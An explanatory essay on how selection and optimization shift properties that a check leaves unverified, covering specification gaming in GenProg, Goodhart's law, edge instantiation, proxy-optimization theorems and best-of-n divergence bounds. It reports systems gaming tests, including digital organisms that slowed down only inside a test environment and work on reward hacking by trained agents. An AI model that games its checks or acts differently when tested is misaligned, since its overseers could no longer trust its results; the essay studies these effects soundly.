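# How optimization changes the unchecked properties of verified outputs

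## What does a passed check leave open?

A computer program, formal proof or engineering design usually has to pass a check, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a simulation under load, before anyone relies on it. A pass settles some properties and leaves the others open, but those still matter to whoever has to read, run or build the result. The unchecked properties tend to change when someone picks the shortest, fastest or highest-scoring of many candidates, or trains a machine to produce such candidates. The change can be large even though nobody wanted it. Compiler writers and engineers have long known cases of this, and new ones now arise when language models write code and proofs under automatic checks.

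### A sorting routine

Suppose someone needs a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The specification is the set of written requirements that the routine must meet, and a first attempt might require only that the numbers it returns are in order. The check is the procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate routine. It could be a test suite that runs the routine on some lists and compares each returned number with the next.

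*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a test by researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty code by breeding variants of it and favouring those that pass more tests. The researchers gave GenProg a buggy sorting program and tests that measured only whether the returned numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

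A second requirement, that the returned list contain the same items as the input, closes this gap. If the check enforces both requirements for every input, every routine it accepts sorts correctly. The valid set, meaning all the routines the check accepts, is still enormous. It includes quicksort, merge sort, and an impractically slow program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. These routines differ in running time, memory use and readability. Each of these is an unchecked property, meaning one in which members of the valid set can differ.

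Early versions of the C++ standard left the worst-case performance of the library's sort open. They limited the number of comparisons to an amount proportional to n log n for a list of n items, but only on average. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) tests the original implementation with a comparison function built to provoke its worst behaviour. Sorting 100 items took 2,773 comparisons, and sorting 6,400 items took 10,262,323. So 64 times as many items took about 3,700 times as many comparisons, whereas growth proportional to n log n would give about 120 times as many. The article describes the test as artificial, but the 2011 revision of the standard did extend the limit to the worst case, so the specification now covers a property it had left partly open.

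Less obviously, a check that a list is sorted leaves open the order of ties, since records with the same key can come in any order. Engineers at Google who wanted to switch to a faster sort found that many of their colleagues' tests compared a program's whole output with a saved copy, ties included. Fixing those tests took a year, according to slides from the C++ conference CppCon (2023). *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* cites Hyrum's law, the observation that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its contract promises.

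Callers can also supply their own comparison function, and some supply one that contradicts itself by putting a before b and also b before a. "In order" then has no meaning, so the two requirements don't limit what the routine does next. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, has considered importing a newer version of the C library's sort because it handles such faulty functions better.

### Where the pressure comes from

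Before any optimization, the properties a check leaves open reflect the habits of whoever or whatever wrote the routine. Most human programmers, for instance, give variables sensible names even when no test requires it. The reference distribution is the range of outputs, with their frequencies, that a generator or a group of people would produce before optimization.

Optimization pressure is how strongly someone selects or trains for a score. The score may be speed (as with most library sorts), brevity, or a numerical reward. *A new implementation for std::sort* (Vaish and Mankowitz, 2023) presents a C++ sort whose routines for very short lists came from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step to earn more reward.

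Even keeping the first candidate that passes puts some pressure on unchecked properties, although it involves no ranking. For example, a generator might write short and long sorting routines equally often, with 40% of the short ones passing but only 10% of the long ones, since a long program has more places for a mistake. Out of 100 candidates, 20 short routines and 5 long ones pass, so four in five accepted routines are short even though the check doesn't measure length. This is a coupling, a link through which improving one thing (here the chance of passing) also changes an unchecked property. The order of search can matter even more. A program that tries candidates from shortest to longest and stops at the first pass returns the shortest valid routine.

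Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from the reference distribution, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is just an ordinary draw when n = 1, but when n = 1,000 the winner typically comes from about the top thousandth by score, so it also has whatever other properties the top scorers share.

Pressure can be measured by the number of candidates or, more generally, by KL divergence, which also applies to training. If p(x) is the probability of output x before optimization and q(x) is its probability afterwards, the KL divergence of q from p, in nats, is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over outputs drawn from q. In the example above, a quarter of all candidates pass, so keeping the first pass makes each valid routine four times as likely as before, and the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. If only one candidate in a hundred passed, it would be ln 100, or about 4.6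 nats. The divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, but not which properties of the outputs changed.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model that generates the outputs. The model attempts a task several times, and an automatic check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, scores each attempt, often with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A training step then makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the others less so, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. A readable program and an unreadable one get the same reward if both pass. But the training step acts on an attempt's whole text, including its style, so features that happen to accompany passing become more frequent, and small biases can build up over many rounds. Developers often limit this by penalizing KL divergence from the starting model.

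### Fooled checks, weak specifications and drift

A check can accept an output that fails the written specification. Lehman and colleagues describe another GenProg experiment, in which the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test code gave that variant and all the others perfect scores. The requirement to match the answers was sound, so fixing the check would have been enough.

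The empty list, by contrast, does meet the requirement that the tests encoded. The fault is a weak specification, which accepts outputs that plainly miss the intended task. A more reliable check of the same specification would accept them more reliably. Proofs do not prevent this. In *BRIDGE*, George, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs together with specifications and proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of their examples is a function that appends a number to a list, but its specification requires only that the list become one item longer. The proof is sound, yet a function that returned the right number of zeros would also satisfy the specification. *BRIDGE* also mentions theorems that establish only that a result is not negative.

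One way to test whether a specification is too weak is to count how many deliberately wrong programs it rejects. George and colleagues found that specifications generated with their better prompting method rejected 61 of 69. That count probably overstates how well the method works, because a specification that no program can meet also rejects every wrong program, and correct programs satisfied the generated specification in only 7 of 178 tasks. It is hard to write a specification that is neither too weak nor too strict, and weak ones also cause problems when developers train models against specifications in the verification language Dafny.

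Drift is a systematic shift in an unchecked property caused by selection or training for something else, and it can occur among outputs that do exactly what someone asked. The GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, provides an example. Zanella (2023), in *stdlib: Remove use of mergesort on qsort*, replaced the merge sort inside the library's sorting function, partly because merge sort needs extra memory, as the Linux news site LWN reported. The replacement also sorted correctly, but it did not keep tied items in their original order, as the merge sort always had. The check worked, and the C standard and POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, described a proper sort, but none of them covered the order of tied items. A number of programs had come to rely on that order, and less than three months later Zanella (2024), in *stdlib: Reinstate stable mergesort implementation on qsort*,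 put the merge sort back.

There is no sharp line between drift and a weak specification, and the same mechanism produces both. Lehman and colleagues describe an optical system, designed by an evolutionary algorithm, that outperformed two earlier solutions by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Thickness was unchecked, and a lens a few millimetres thicker than usual would count as harmless drift. At 20 metres the design is useless, and people say that the specification should have ruled it out. Similarly, when researchers capped the processor time that a program could use, GenProg produced some programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Elapsed time was unchecked, and a delay of one second would have been only a nuisance.

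These shifts are non-adversarial, meaning that no part of the process aims at them. Zanella did not intend to reorder ties, and GenProg only copies and mutates programs and counts the tests they pass. Even something that looks like deceit can arise this way. Charles Ofria, a contributor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to keep their copying speed from improving, so his system measured every mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated any that copied itself faster than its parent. The speeds rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped copying when those inputs appeared. Selection had removed only the fast copiers that showed their speed in the test, so the check was fooled without anyone intending it.

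### Goodhart's law and edge instantiation

Goodhart's law is the best-known general statement about such effects. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997) with the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

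*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes a goal from a proxy, which is the quantity that someone actually optimizes. For the sorting routine, the proxy is the score, such as speed, and the goal is any unchecked property that someone cares about. The paper describes four variants, including regressional, causal and adversarial Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest proxy values also picks favorable noise, and the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises marks by editing them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

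Extremal Goodhart is the variant that matters most for unchecked properties. Strong selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, the relation may be the same everywhere but more complicated than anyone noticed. Suppose the goal equals M − M²/100, where M is the proxy. The goal rises almost in a straight line for M between 0 and 10, so anyone who had seen only that range would push M as high as possible. But the goal peaks at M = 50 and falls back to zero at M = 100. Second, the relation itself may change at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge reads too low beyond its design limit, so measured wind no longer relates to storm damage as it did in ordinary weather.

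*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. People base their expectations of what a sorting routine looks like on routines that people wrote, and a search over millions of candidates can easily end up outside that range.

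*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the taxonomy's regressional variant hardly resembles the original law, and that the "adversarial" variant is too broad to be of much use. The taxonomy also doesn't specify how bad the outcome gets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long.

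An older idea, edge instantiation, comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is the hypothesis that, for most goals one might formalize for an advanced AI system, the best-scoring solution lies at an edge of the solution space and looks to people like a weird extreme. The article *edge instantiation* gives the example of a system whose goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible. The best-scoring solution makes the faces molecule-sized, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. Size was not part of the goal, but maximizing the number of faces pushed it to its limit, and the article stresses that this is "not because the agent was perverse".

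Accepting any solution that is good enough, instead of the best one, may not avoid this, according to the article, because a single optimizing step anywhere in the process can bring the extreme back. If the part that proposes solutions happens to minimize its own use of disk space, the acceptable solution it proposes may be extreme. The search that starts from the shortest program works the same way. The article relies mostly on imagined cases, so on its own it only makes the tendency plausible, though there is now a proof that, under certain assumptions, attributes left out of a score go to their minimum.

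## Why would optimization push an unchecked property to an extreme?

The idea behind that proof appeared earlier in *Of myths and moonshine*, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. The article *edge instantiation* builds on the same remark.

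Leaving variables out of an objective isn't enough to make them extreme. Suppose an operator uses a program to configure a web service so that it answers requests in about 50 milliseconds. If an ordinary configuration already does that, the program can choose it, and the number of machines and their electricity use stay ordinary too. The program is more likely to push those variables to extremes if the operator asks for something unusual, such as the fastest possible answer.

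But a modest target can hide an unusual one when chance plays a part. Let the score be −(t − 50)², where t is the response time in milliseconds. Response times vary at random, and the average score equals

−(average of t − 50)² − (variance of t).

An ordinary configuration can bring the first term to zero, which leaves only the variance to improve. A standard deviation of 10 milliseconds lowers the score by 100 points on average, and a standard deviation of 1 millisecond lowers it by 1 point. The best possible variance is zero, and no ordinary service comes close to that. A configuration therefore scores higher if it keeps hundreds of machines idle in case of a surge, or turns away unusual requests, although neither is part of the objective. How extreme the configuration becomes depends on what the optimizer can control. A program that can only choose among three settings can't reduce the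 variance much.

So Russell's claim needs a further condition, one that links the variables in the objective to the variables outside it.

### A shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, link optimization to extreme values of unchecked properties through a limited resource. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a floor, the lowest value it can take. A person's utility U rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The optimizer works on a proxy that rises with only J < L of the attributes and ignores the rest, which correspond to unchecked properties. It changes the state bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go, and the model assumes almost nothing about the route.

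Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose instead that an unmentioned attribute were above its floor. Because cost rises with every attribute, lowering that one slightly would free some of the resource for a mentioned attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy, so the old state wasn't the best one. The argument holds however little of the resource the unmentioned attribute uses and whatever the person values.

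Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It also eventually fell when the proxy contained any other pair of attributes.

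This example illustrates the model with made-up numbers, but the constraint comes from the paper. The four attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), where their squares sum to exactly 100, and none can go below 0. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, and the value is the sum of all four. Suppose the optimizer raises the first two equally and lowers the last two equally.

| State | Proxy | Value |
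| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14, or 1%, and lowers the value by 1.86. The gain is small because an attribute at 1 uses just one unit of the budget, and one more unit barely raises an attribute already at 7. A process that maximizes the proxy still takes this step, because any increase in the proxy counts.

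Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra cost. Here the extra utility is always 1 and the extra cost is twice the attribute's current level, so an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for the first two attributes and about 0.07 for the last two, so moving budget from the last two to the first two raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and moving more budget in the same direction lowers utility.

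The same exchange works on a computer program. Imagine a routine with five optional input guards, meaning tests that stop it if, say, the list is missing or too long. Each guard costs one instruction. The specification covers only well-formed inputs, so the routine is valid with any combination of guards, which gives 32 valid versions. A version chosen at random has 2.5 guards on average. The shortest has none, because deleting a guard from any other version leaves a valid program that is one instruction shorter. (Real compilers also remove some guards.)

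### How bad is the minimum?

Theorem 1 does not establish whether the final state is bad. Starting from (1, 1, 2, 2), which is worth 6, the same optimization also ends at 14.14, which in this case is a large improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy brings utility to u or below, for any level u. First, for every u, the states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to states that the cost function rules out or that are worth less than u. Second, some attribute that the proxy leaves out must have a low enough lower bound.

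The proof extends the exchange argument. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy value. Lowering an unmentioned attribute further from that state frees resource for a mentioned one, which raises the proxy above that of any state worth at least u. The states with the highest proxy values must therefore be worth less than u. The converse also holds, so without compactness the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. Compactness roughly requires diminishing returns. Three conditions together are sufficient: each attribute's sensitivity never increases and falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the extra resource needed per unit of each attribute never drops below some positive amount.

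An example from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows why the floor, the lowest level an attribute can reach, matters. Two attributes, x and y, have a combined value of x + y, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. With both floors at 0, maximizing x alone leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, for a value of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. Lowering the floor of y to −3 raises x only to about 4.31 and reduces the value to about 1.31. Since x can never pass 4.33, lowering the floor further reduces the value by almost the same amount.

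Neth objects that Theorem 2 does not show that real floors are low enough to cause harm, and that its condition is too strong. Compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, yet optimizing a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute the proxy omits starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimization ends in a worse state than it started in. His example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If no number of minimally significant papers would be as good as the department's present output, the policy will eventually do harm.

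Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary. The four-attribute example violates it, because a state with only the third attribute at zero can be worth up to 17.3, more than the starting 16. The value still falls because both unmentioned attributes go to zero.

For programs and designs, the possible harm depends largely on whether the unchecked property has a natural limit. A routine can't have fewer than zero guards or comments, so the harm is at most that of having none. Running time and memory use have no comparable upper limit, and neither did the thickness of the lens that grew to more than 20 metres.

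### Corners

A related result from linear programming, the study of maximizing a linear score under linear limits, also covers the variables in the objective. The feasible set is a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and if it is bounded, at least one best solution lies at a corner. To see why, take a best solution that isn't at a corner. It lies in the interior of a straight segment inside the feasible set. If the score changed along that segment, moving in one direction would improve it, which is impossible for a best solution. So the score is constant along the segment, and moving to the end doesn't lower it. Repeating this leads to a corner.

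Corners have many variables at their limits. If a problem has m resource limits and a floor of zero for each variable, and a best solution exists, then at least one best solution has no more than m variables above zero. A factory that could make 50 products from three scarce materials can therefore maximize a linear profit by making at most three of them.

This is why a small correction to a score can have either no effect or far too large an effect. Suppose someone notices the missing guards and starts awarding half a point for each guard included, while still deducting one point per instruction. The highest-scoring version still has no guards, because each one lowers the total by half a point. At 1.1 points per guard, the highest-scoring version has all five. No fixed award per guard makes two or three guards score higher than both none and five.

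*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm such a jump can do. In its example, an agent divides its time among three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, such as 20. The agent must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and after each visit to the goal it waits a long time in the common state. The achievable divisions of time form a flat triangle, with the intended behaviour at the top corner. A slight distortion of the reward could give the intermediate state some credit for being a step towards the goal. If the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough, the best-scoring behaviour then jumps to another corner, where the agent stays in the intermediate state forever and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

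A curved limit, such as one on the sum of squares, makes this less extreme. If the proxy is linear, the balance between the attributes it includes then changes smoothly with their weights, but the attributes it omits still go to their minimum values.

### Shared cost, correlation and no coupling

The exchange argument applies when a property and the score depend on the same resource. Guards and brevity both depend on the number of instructions, because every guard uses one. A thorough optimizer will keep deleting guards as long as each deletion improves the score.

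Other properties are only correlated with the score. Suppose programmers who write short sorting routines also tend to like recursion, in which a routine calls itself, even where a loop would be equally short. Selecting the shortest of their routines would then yield more recursion than average. The size of the shift depends on the strength of the correlation and the amount of selection, but nothing pushes recursion to a limit, because rewriting a recursive routine as a loop wouldn't change its score. The correlation also holds in the reference distribution but may disappear among programs unlike any that people write, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

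Both kinds of coupling can affect the same property in opposite directions. Careful programmers may write routines that are both faster and better guarded than average, so light selection, such as picking the fastest of ten human routines, would tend to increase the number of guards. But guards take time to run, so heavy selection, such as a search over all possible routines, would remove them all. Neth makes a related point about proxies that people choose for their correlation with what they value. Theorem 1 requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it mentions, but those attributes needn't be ones that anyone values. A past correlation therefore gives no protection once the valued attributes compete with the proxy for the same resource.

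Some properties are unrelated to the score. A compiler normally discards the names of local variables, so the names don't affect the number of instructions. Unless they happen to correlate with the routine's length, the shortest of 1,000 routines has names like those in any other routine from the same generator. These names vary randomly between runs unless the generator consistently produces certain ones. The order of a search can still determine the names, even though they don't affect the score. For example, a program that tries names alphabetically and keeps the first of several equally short routines will keep choosing the name "a".

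Editing a finished output can often show which of the three cases applies. If changing only the property changes the score, there is a shared cost or some other direct effect. If the score stays the same but high-scoring outputs differ from ordinary ones in that property, the coupling is a correlation.

### When the extreme does not appear

Optimization pushes an unchecked property to an extreme only when maintaining that property uses the resource being minimized. If a guard runs while the processor would otherwise be waiting for data, it takes no extra time, so deleting it wouldn't make the program faster, though it would still make the program shorter.

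A small valid set also limits how far optimization can move the property. If the specification requires three particular guards out of the five, only four of the 32 versions remain valid. They have four guards on average and the shortest has three, so even perfect optimization removes only one guard compared with the average random choice. The generator can also impose a limit, because a search can't return an unguarded routine if it never generates one.

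Stopping early is another exception. In the four-attribute example, the value is highest when the proxy reaches 10, about 71% of its maximum, and stays at or above its starting level until the proxy passes 14, or 99%. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) covers a much more general setting and gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

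Whether stopping early helps depends on how the optimizer raises the proxy, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it could begin by destroying a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Unless that is ruled out, the best worst-case plan is to switch the optimizer off immediately. The guarantee improves if they assume that the optimizer wastes nothing. Then, if the proxy includes the attributes to which utility is most sensitive, and assigns them the same value as the person does, every small improvement in the proxy near the start also raises utility.

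Somebody also has to know when to stop optimizing. Neth suggests watching whether true utility is rising or falling, which is easier than measuring its level. That seems reasonable for a public policy whose effects people can feel, but it is harder for an unchecked property, which may get worse for a long time before anybody looks at it.

### Scores that mention every attribute

The optimizer so far has given no weight to the unmentioned attributes, but the agent in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives them some weight. It divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and its behaviour reflects both the evaluation, with weight λ, and the true objective, with weight 1 − λ. The model is a version of one by the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure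 ones.

Wang and Huang prove that an unevaluated dimension never gets more effort than it would under the true objective. Whether it gets any depends on how much the first bit of effort improves quality. For example, if two dimensions matter equally, quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort, the ideal split is 50 and 50. If λ is 0.8 and the evaluation covers only the first dimension, at its true weight, the agent acts as if the second were worth a fifth as much, and the split becomes about 96 and 4. The second dimension still gets some effort because the slope of the square root is infinite at zero. If quality rose less steeply at first, that effort could fall to zero.

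Optimization can push a property to an extreme even when the score includes everything that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) analyzes agents whose objective, or proxy, rises with every attribute a person values but may trade the attributes off at different rates than the person would. When the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind takes human value to a level η or below, in the limit of strong optimization, exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For example, suppose an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The point with the most meals and no satisfaction is on the frontier, so some proxy that rises with both quantities has its maximum there.

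In the four-attribute example, optimizing a proxy that weights the first attribute a hundred times as heavily as each of the others leads to a state near (10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). That state is worth about 10.3, less than the 14.14 reached with a proxy that omits two attributes. So a score that covers every property can do worse than an incomplete one if its weights are bad enough.

A proxy that mentions every attribute provides some protection. Optimizing it leads to the frontier, where every state in the four-attribute example is worth at least 10. The optimizer can't end at the worst state, (0, 0, 0, 0), because raising any attribute raises the proxy. Cross and colleagues show that reaching the very worst value requires a feasible set of an unusual shape, with a state that is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other feasible state. They also stress that they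 have proved only that harmful proxies exist. Estimating how likely training is to produce one would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model does not include.

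## How far does an unchecked property move?

When an unchecked property competes with the score for the same resource, optimization pushes the property to its limit only if it continues long enough, and most selection stops long before that. Someone who draws 100 sorting routines from a language model and keeps the fastest has seen only a tiny part of the valid set. How far the other properties move depends on the reference distribution, the number of candidates and the coupling between each property and the score. An exact formula gives this movement in the simplest case.

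### One property under best-of-n

Suppose the score S and the property P are jointly normal in the reference distribution, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of the two. Rescale S so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If P has mean μ, standard deviation σ and correlation r with S, then

P = μ + σ(r·S + √(1 − r²)·W),

where W is a standard normal variable independent of S. Best-of-n picks the candidate with the largest S and ignores W, so the winner's W still averages zero. The winner's S averages m(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. The average shift in P is therefore

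r · σ · m(n).

The value of m(n) is about 1.77 for n = 16, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. With r = 0.3, the property moves by 0.53, 0.75 and 0.97 standard deviations.

For example, suppose routines have 20 lines of comments on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between speed and comments is −0.3. The fastest of 100 routines then has 12.5 lines on average, and the fastest of 1,000 has about 10. Each added candidate has less effect than the one before, because m(n) grows roughly like √(2 ln n). The fastest of a million would still have more than 5 lines on average.

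A shift of this size is hard to see in a single output. The part of P that comes from W varies as much as before, so the fastest of 100 routines has more comments than the average routine about 22% of the time. Over 100 separate tasks, though, the average shift is nearly eight times its standard error, so counting the comments will reveal it.

### Many properties at once

A program has hundreds of properties that nobody checks, and one selection step can't move all of them far if they are uncorrelated with each other. To see why, rescale the properties P₁, P₂, … to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r₁, r₂, … be their correlations with the score. Subtract from the score the part that the properties predict, which is r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + …. The variance of what remains is

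1 − (r₁² + r₂² + …).

A variance can't be negative, so the squared correlations sum to at most 1. At most 11 such properties can have a correlation of 0.3 or more with the score, in either direction. If 100 of them are equally strongly correlated with the score, each has a correlation of at most 0.1, and picking the best of 1,000 candidates moves each one by at most 0.32 standard deviations.

Many properties are correlated. Comments, blank lines, long variable names and input guards all make a program longer, so in effect they all measure length, and selection for brevity can reduce all four together. A later selection step with a different score can also move properties that the first step did not affect.

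### A limit for any kind of selection

The formula needs a normal score and a known correlation. A more general result limits the shift without any information about the score. If P is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and K is the KL divergence of the optimized distribution from the reference distribution, then the mean of P moves by at most

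σ√(2K).

Mroueh (2024) states this bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* for the reward that a language model earns, but the same mathematics applies to any numerical property of an output. No algorithm can exceed the bound at the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for the normal case. It starts from a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f after optimization is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f before optimization. Take f = t(P − μ) for some positive t. For a normal P, the average of e^f before optimization is e^(t²σ²/2), so t times the shift is at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

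shift ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For best-of-n, K is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this limit, let u be the fraction of reference outputs that score below the chosen one. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)), which equals the limit above.

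Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Several earlier papers had given it as the exact value. In their counterexample, a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability, and the score prefers one of them. Always producing the preferred output would give a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the reference distribution, and the true divergence can't exceed that however large n is. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. It is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain duplicates, as with long texts.

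| Candidates | Expected maximum m(n) | Shift at r = 0.3 | Largest divergence (nats) | Limit on any shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 3.62 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 5.91 | 3.44 |

The second, third and fifth columns are in standard deviations. The limit is only slightly above m(n), the distance a property moves if it is perfectly correlated with a normal score. So the limit is nearly as tight as possible when the coupling is unknown, but a weakly coupled property moves much less.

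The σ in the bound is the sub-Gaussian parameter, which equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution but can be much larger for other distributions. Suppose 1% of routines call an outside library, and those that do always score higher than those that don't. The best of 100 routines then calls the library whenever at least one candidate does. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, a rise of 0.62. Counted as 0 or 1, the library call has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it has moved by more than six standard deviations. The correct σ is about 0.33, which gives a limit of 0.88, and the actual rise is within it.

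For rare features, a cruder rule is more useful. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so a flaw that appears in 1 in 10,000 routines can appear in at most 1% of the selected routines when n = 100.

### The check is a selection step too

As in the earlier sorting example, keeping only the outputs that pass a check, at pass rate p, produces a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, which limits the shift to σ√(2 ln(1/p)). The limit is 1.7 standard deviations at a pass rate of 25% and about 3.0 at 1%, which is higher than the limit for choosing the best of 100 outputs. These limits are for the check alone, before any selection for speed or brevity.

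A low pass rate allows a large shift in an unchecked property but does not cause one. Suppose an output passes when some normally distributed quality, such as the care that went into it, exceeds a threshold. If 1% of outputs pass, their average quality is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a property with a correlation of 0.3 to that quality shifts by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. A property unrelated to passing doesn't shift at all. The possible shift is largest on tasks the generator rarely solves, so its accepted solutions to hard problems can differ more from its ordinary work than its accepted solutions to easy ones can. A stricter check removes more bad outputs but also allows larger shifts in the properties it doesn't measure.

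People often filter outputs and then rank those that pass. The divergences of the two steps add up, so the limit on the combined shift is smaller than the sum of the separate limits. Taking the best of 100 outputs that all passed a 1% check gives a divergence of at most 4.6 + 3.6 = 8.2 nats, which limits the shift to 4.1 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for filtering alone and 2.7 for ranking alone. This takes about 10,000 attempts, and picking the best of 10,000 without a check has almost exactly the same limit.

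The two steps can also have opposite effects, for example if guarded routines pass more often but run more slowly. Errors in the two steps have different effects too. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a safety filter followed by a reward model, a model trained to predict how good people will find an answer. Unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepts enter the pool, and errors in the reward model then influence which answer is selected from it.

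### Heavy tails

Running times, file sizes and financial losses often have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In that case, a small KL divergence doesn't limit how far the average can move. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

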